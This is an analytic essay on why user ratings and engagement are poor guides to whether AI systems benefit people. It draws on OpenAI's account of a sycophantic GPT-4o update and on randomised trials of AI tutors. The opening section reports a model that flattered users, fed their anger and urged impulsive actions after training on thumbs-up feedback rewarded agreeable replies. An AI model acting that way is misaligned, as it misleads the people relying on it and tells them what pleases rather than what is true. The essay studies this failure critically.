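On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a product that people rated well went wrong.

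During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring replies. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

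Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up marks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one, with positive results. The only warning came from some of the company's expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

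This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But it is strong evidence about the final test. The users were unpaid and had their own reasons for using ChatGPT, so the test was about as close to real use as an evaluation can get. Their feedback and behaviour both favoured the flattering version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they go on enjoying, because long-term satisfaction still measures what users like. OpenAI later said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user tests looked good, and would add sycophancy to its standard checks.

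### Tutors judged by what students learn

AI tutors are a good way to test whether use and enthusiasm predict benefit, because students can later take an exam without the tutor. Students may like a tutor that does the thinking for them but learn little from it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

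Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured results in ordinary teaching. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one of them, held in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In about half of the classes, chosen at random, teachers used Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a shared tablet or computer. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

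Oreopoulos and Low ran their own trial for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. In their daily remedial sessions, pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

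In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials. The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The researchers randomly gave 15 of 30 instructors access for their classes in autumn 2025.

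| Trial | Students | Use of the tutor | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Tennessee | about 2,500 | 96% messaged it at least once | +0.06 to +0.08 per year on a mathematics test |
| Maryland | 2,379 | about 15% used it at least once | −0.37 on final grades in sections of the same course |

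In Sierra Leone, classes averaged about 15 hours with the tutor, although the researchers had asked for 12, and teachers in every focus group described excited pupils. Test scores also improved, by enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But the strongest pupils gained most, with an estimated benefit of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and only 0.06 for one who started equally far below. Reports that pupils enjoyed the lessons could not have shown this difference. The tutor may not account for the whole gain, because the classes with Gemini also had devices, pair work and a set lesson structure.

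In Tennessee, a count of users would have overstated how much pupils used Khanmigo. Nearly everyone tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Pupils also practised on Khan Academy for about 30 extra minutes a week, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what other research would predict for that much practice without AI. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasises the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of participation. That figure also covers the practice and the tutor together, so it can't show that the tutor helped.

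The Maryland result is harder to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used the assistant, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations. If it had come entirely from the students who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations, which is implausible. Access could have done harm in other ways, for example if instructors taught differently because they expected the assistant to help. Recorded participation in online course activities fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations. But with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers could also have shifted the result, and the estimate for all courses was not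 significant at the 5% level. The trial is a reason to doubt that access alone helps, but it is weak evidence about tutoring itself.

Another trial from November had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Supervised exams measure learning better than final grades, which can include work that students did with AI at home.

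Data on use are even weaker evidence without a randomised comparison. Barshay describes a study of about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to an AI tutor called Goblins. Those who solved more than 50 problems in a year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. But pupils who choose to do more mathematics may score higher with or without the tutor.

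### Expert raters, later ratings and trials

Experts can spot faults that lay people accept, as OpenAI's testers partly did, but they are less reliable at predicting how much someone else will benefit. In *StudentBench*, students took a practice GRE test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Those with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, and did about as well as those with a human tutor. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by different models, and tended to prefer those by Anthropic's models. Yet some models that the experts ranked low taught about as well as the human tutors.

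Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed explains part of this. The models' typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds. In the mathematical section, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. An expert can't see these effects by reading a lesson plan. However, the links did not appear in the verbal section. The experts may also have been right about smaller differences. Each model had only about 160 sessions, and it counted as equivalent to a human tutor if the data ruled out a difference of more than about four points. Four points is two-thirds of the average benefit of AI tutoring, so a model could count as equivalent and still teach somewhat worse than a person.

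Experts are also expensive, and the graders in GDPval needed more than an hour per comparison. A cheaper remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the reply. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Cheng's work suggests that using a separate rater would help only partly. In a second experiment, 804 people read a reply about an invented conflict and also rated the flattering version 9% higher, though the researchers had asked them to imagine being the user.

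A later survey works when people eventually find out what happened. If Ana's shop asked her after ten days, she would know that the money had not arrived. But the shop would get fewer answers, and possibly a larger share from people with a complaint. Waiting helps much less when students rate a tutor, because even after a year a student can't tell what she would have learned without the tutor.

Students also need to be tested after a delay, because an immediate gain may fade. Oreopoulos and Low describe a related experiment in which AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question but had only small, uncertain effects on a short test a week later. *StudentBench* tested students immediately, so it did not measure how much they retained over time.

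Raters with more time and better tools can catch errors they would otherwise miss. In the shop's planned comparison of two agents, outside rating cost $1,250 at three minutes per conversation. Letting raters look up each refund might take eight minutes per conversation and cost about $3,300, which seems worth paying when a wrong refund is the main risk. Lookups work for claims that can be checked against a record, but not for advice such as whether a user should apologise to a friend. They also test whether a reply is true, which is different from whether it would mislead an ordinary customer who never checks.

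Outcome trials avoid most of these problems but are slow and need many people. Researchers would need about 3,200 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.07 standard deviations, roughly the size of the Tennessee gain. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces that number, while assigning whole classes increases it because classmates tend to be similar. Even the Sierra Leone trial left a wide range for the effect, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro six weeks into the nine-week trial, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Such trials are too slow for developers who choose between versions every week, but one trial can test whether the ratings they use for those choices are related to learning.

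### When enjoyment is the purpose

Someone who plays a fantasy game or chats with a companion app for fun may only want to enjoy it. Requiring the system to improve that person's life would be a strange standard, and few people would apply it to a novel. For such uses, defenders of ratings can reasonably argue that the user's enjoyment is itself the outcome, so continue rates suit a game like LIGHT.

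The reply is weaker when the same system also gives advice. Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that users increasingly turn to AI for emotional advice and personal support as well as companionship. Someone may start a conversation for company and end up deciding to leave a job. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the withdrawn update was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

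A person's enjoyment of a conversation can also differ from their later opinion of it. A companion app's developer could ask users a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time, and compare the answers with the ratings they gave on the day. The user is still the only judge, which is right when nobody else is affected. But each conflict in Cheng's experiment involved another person, who might have been owed an apology and had no say in the rating.
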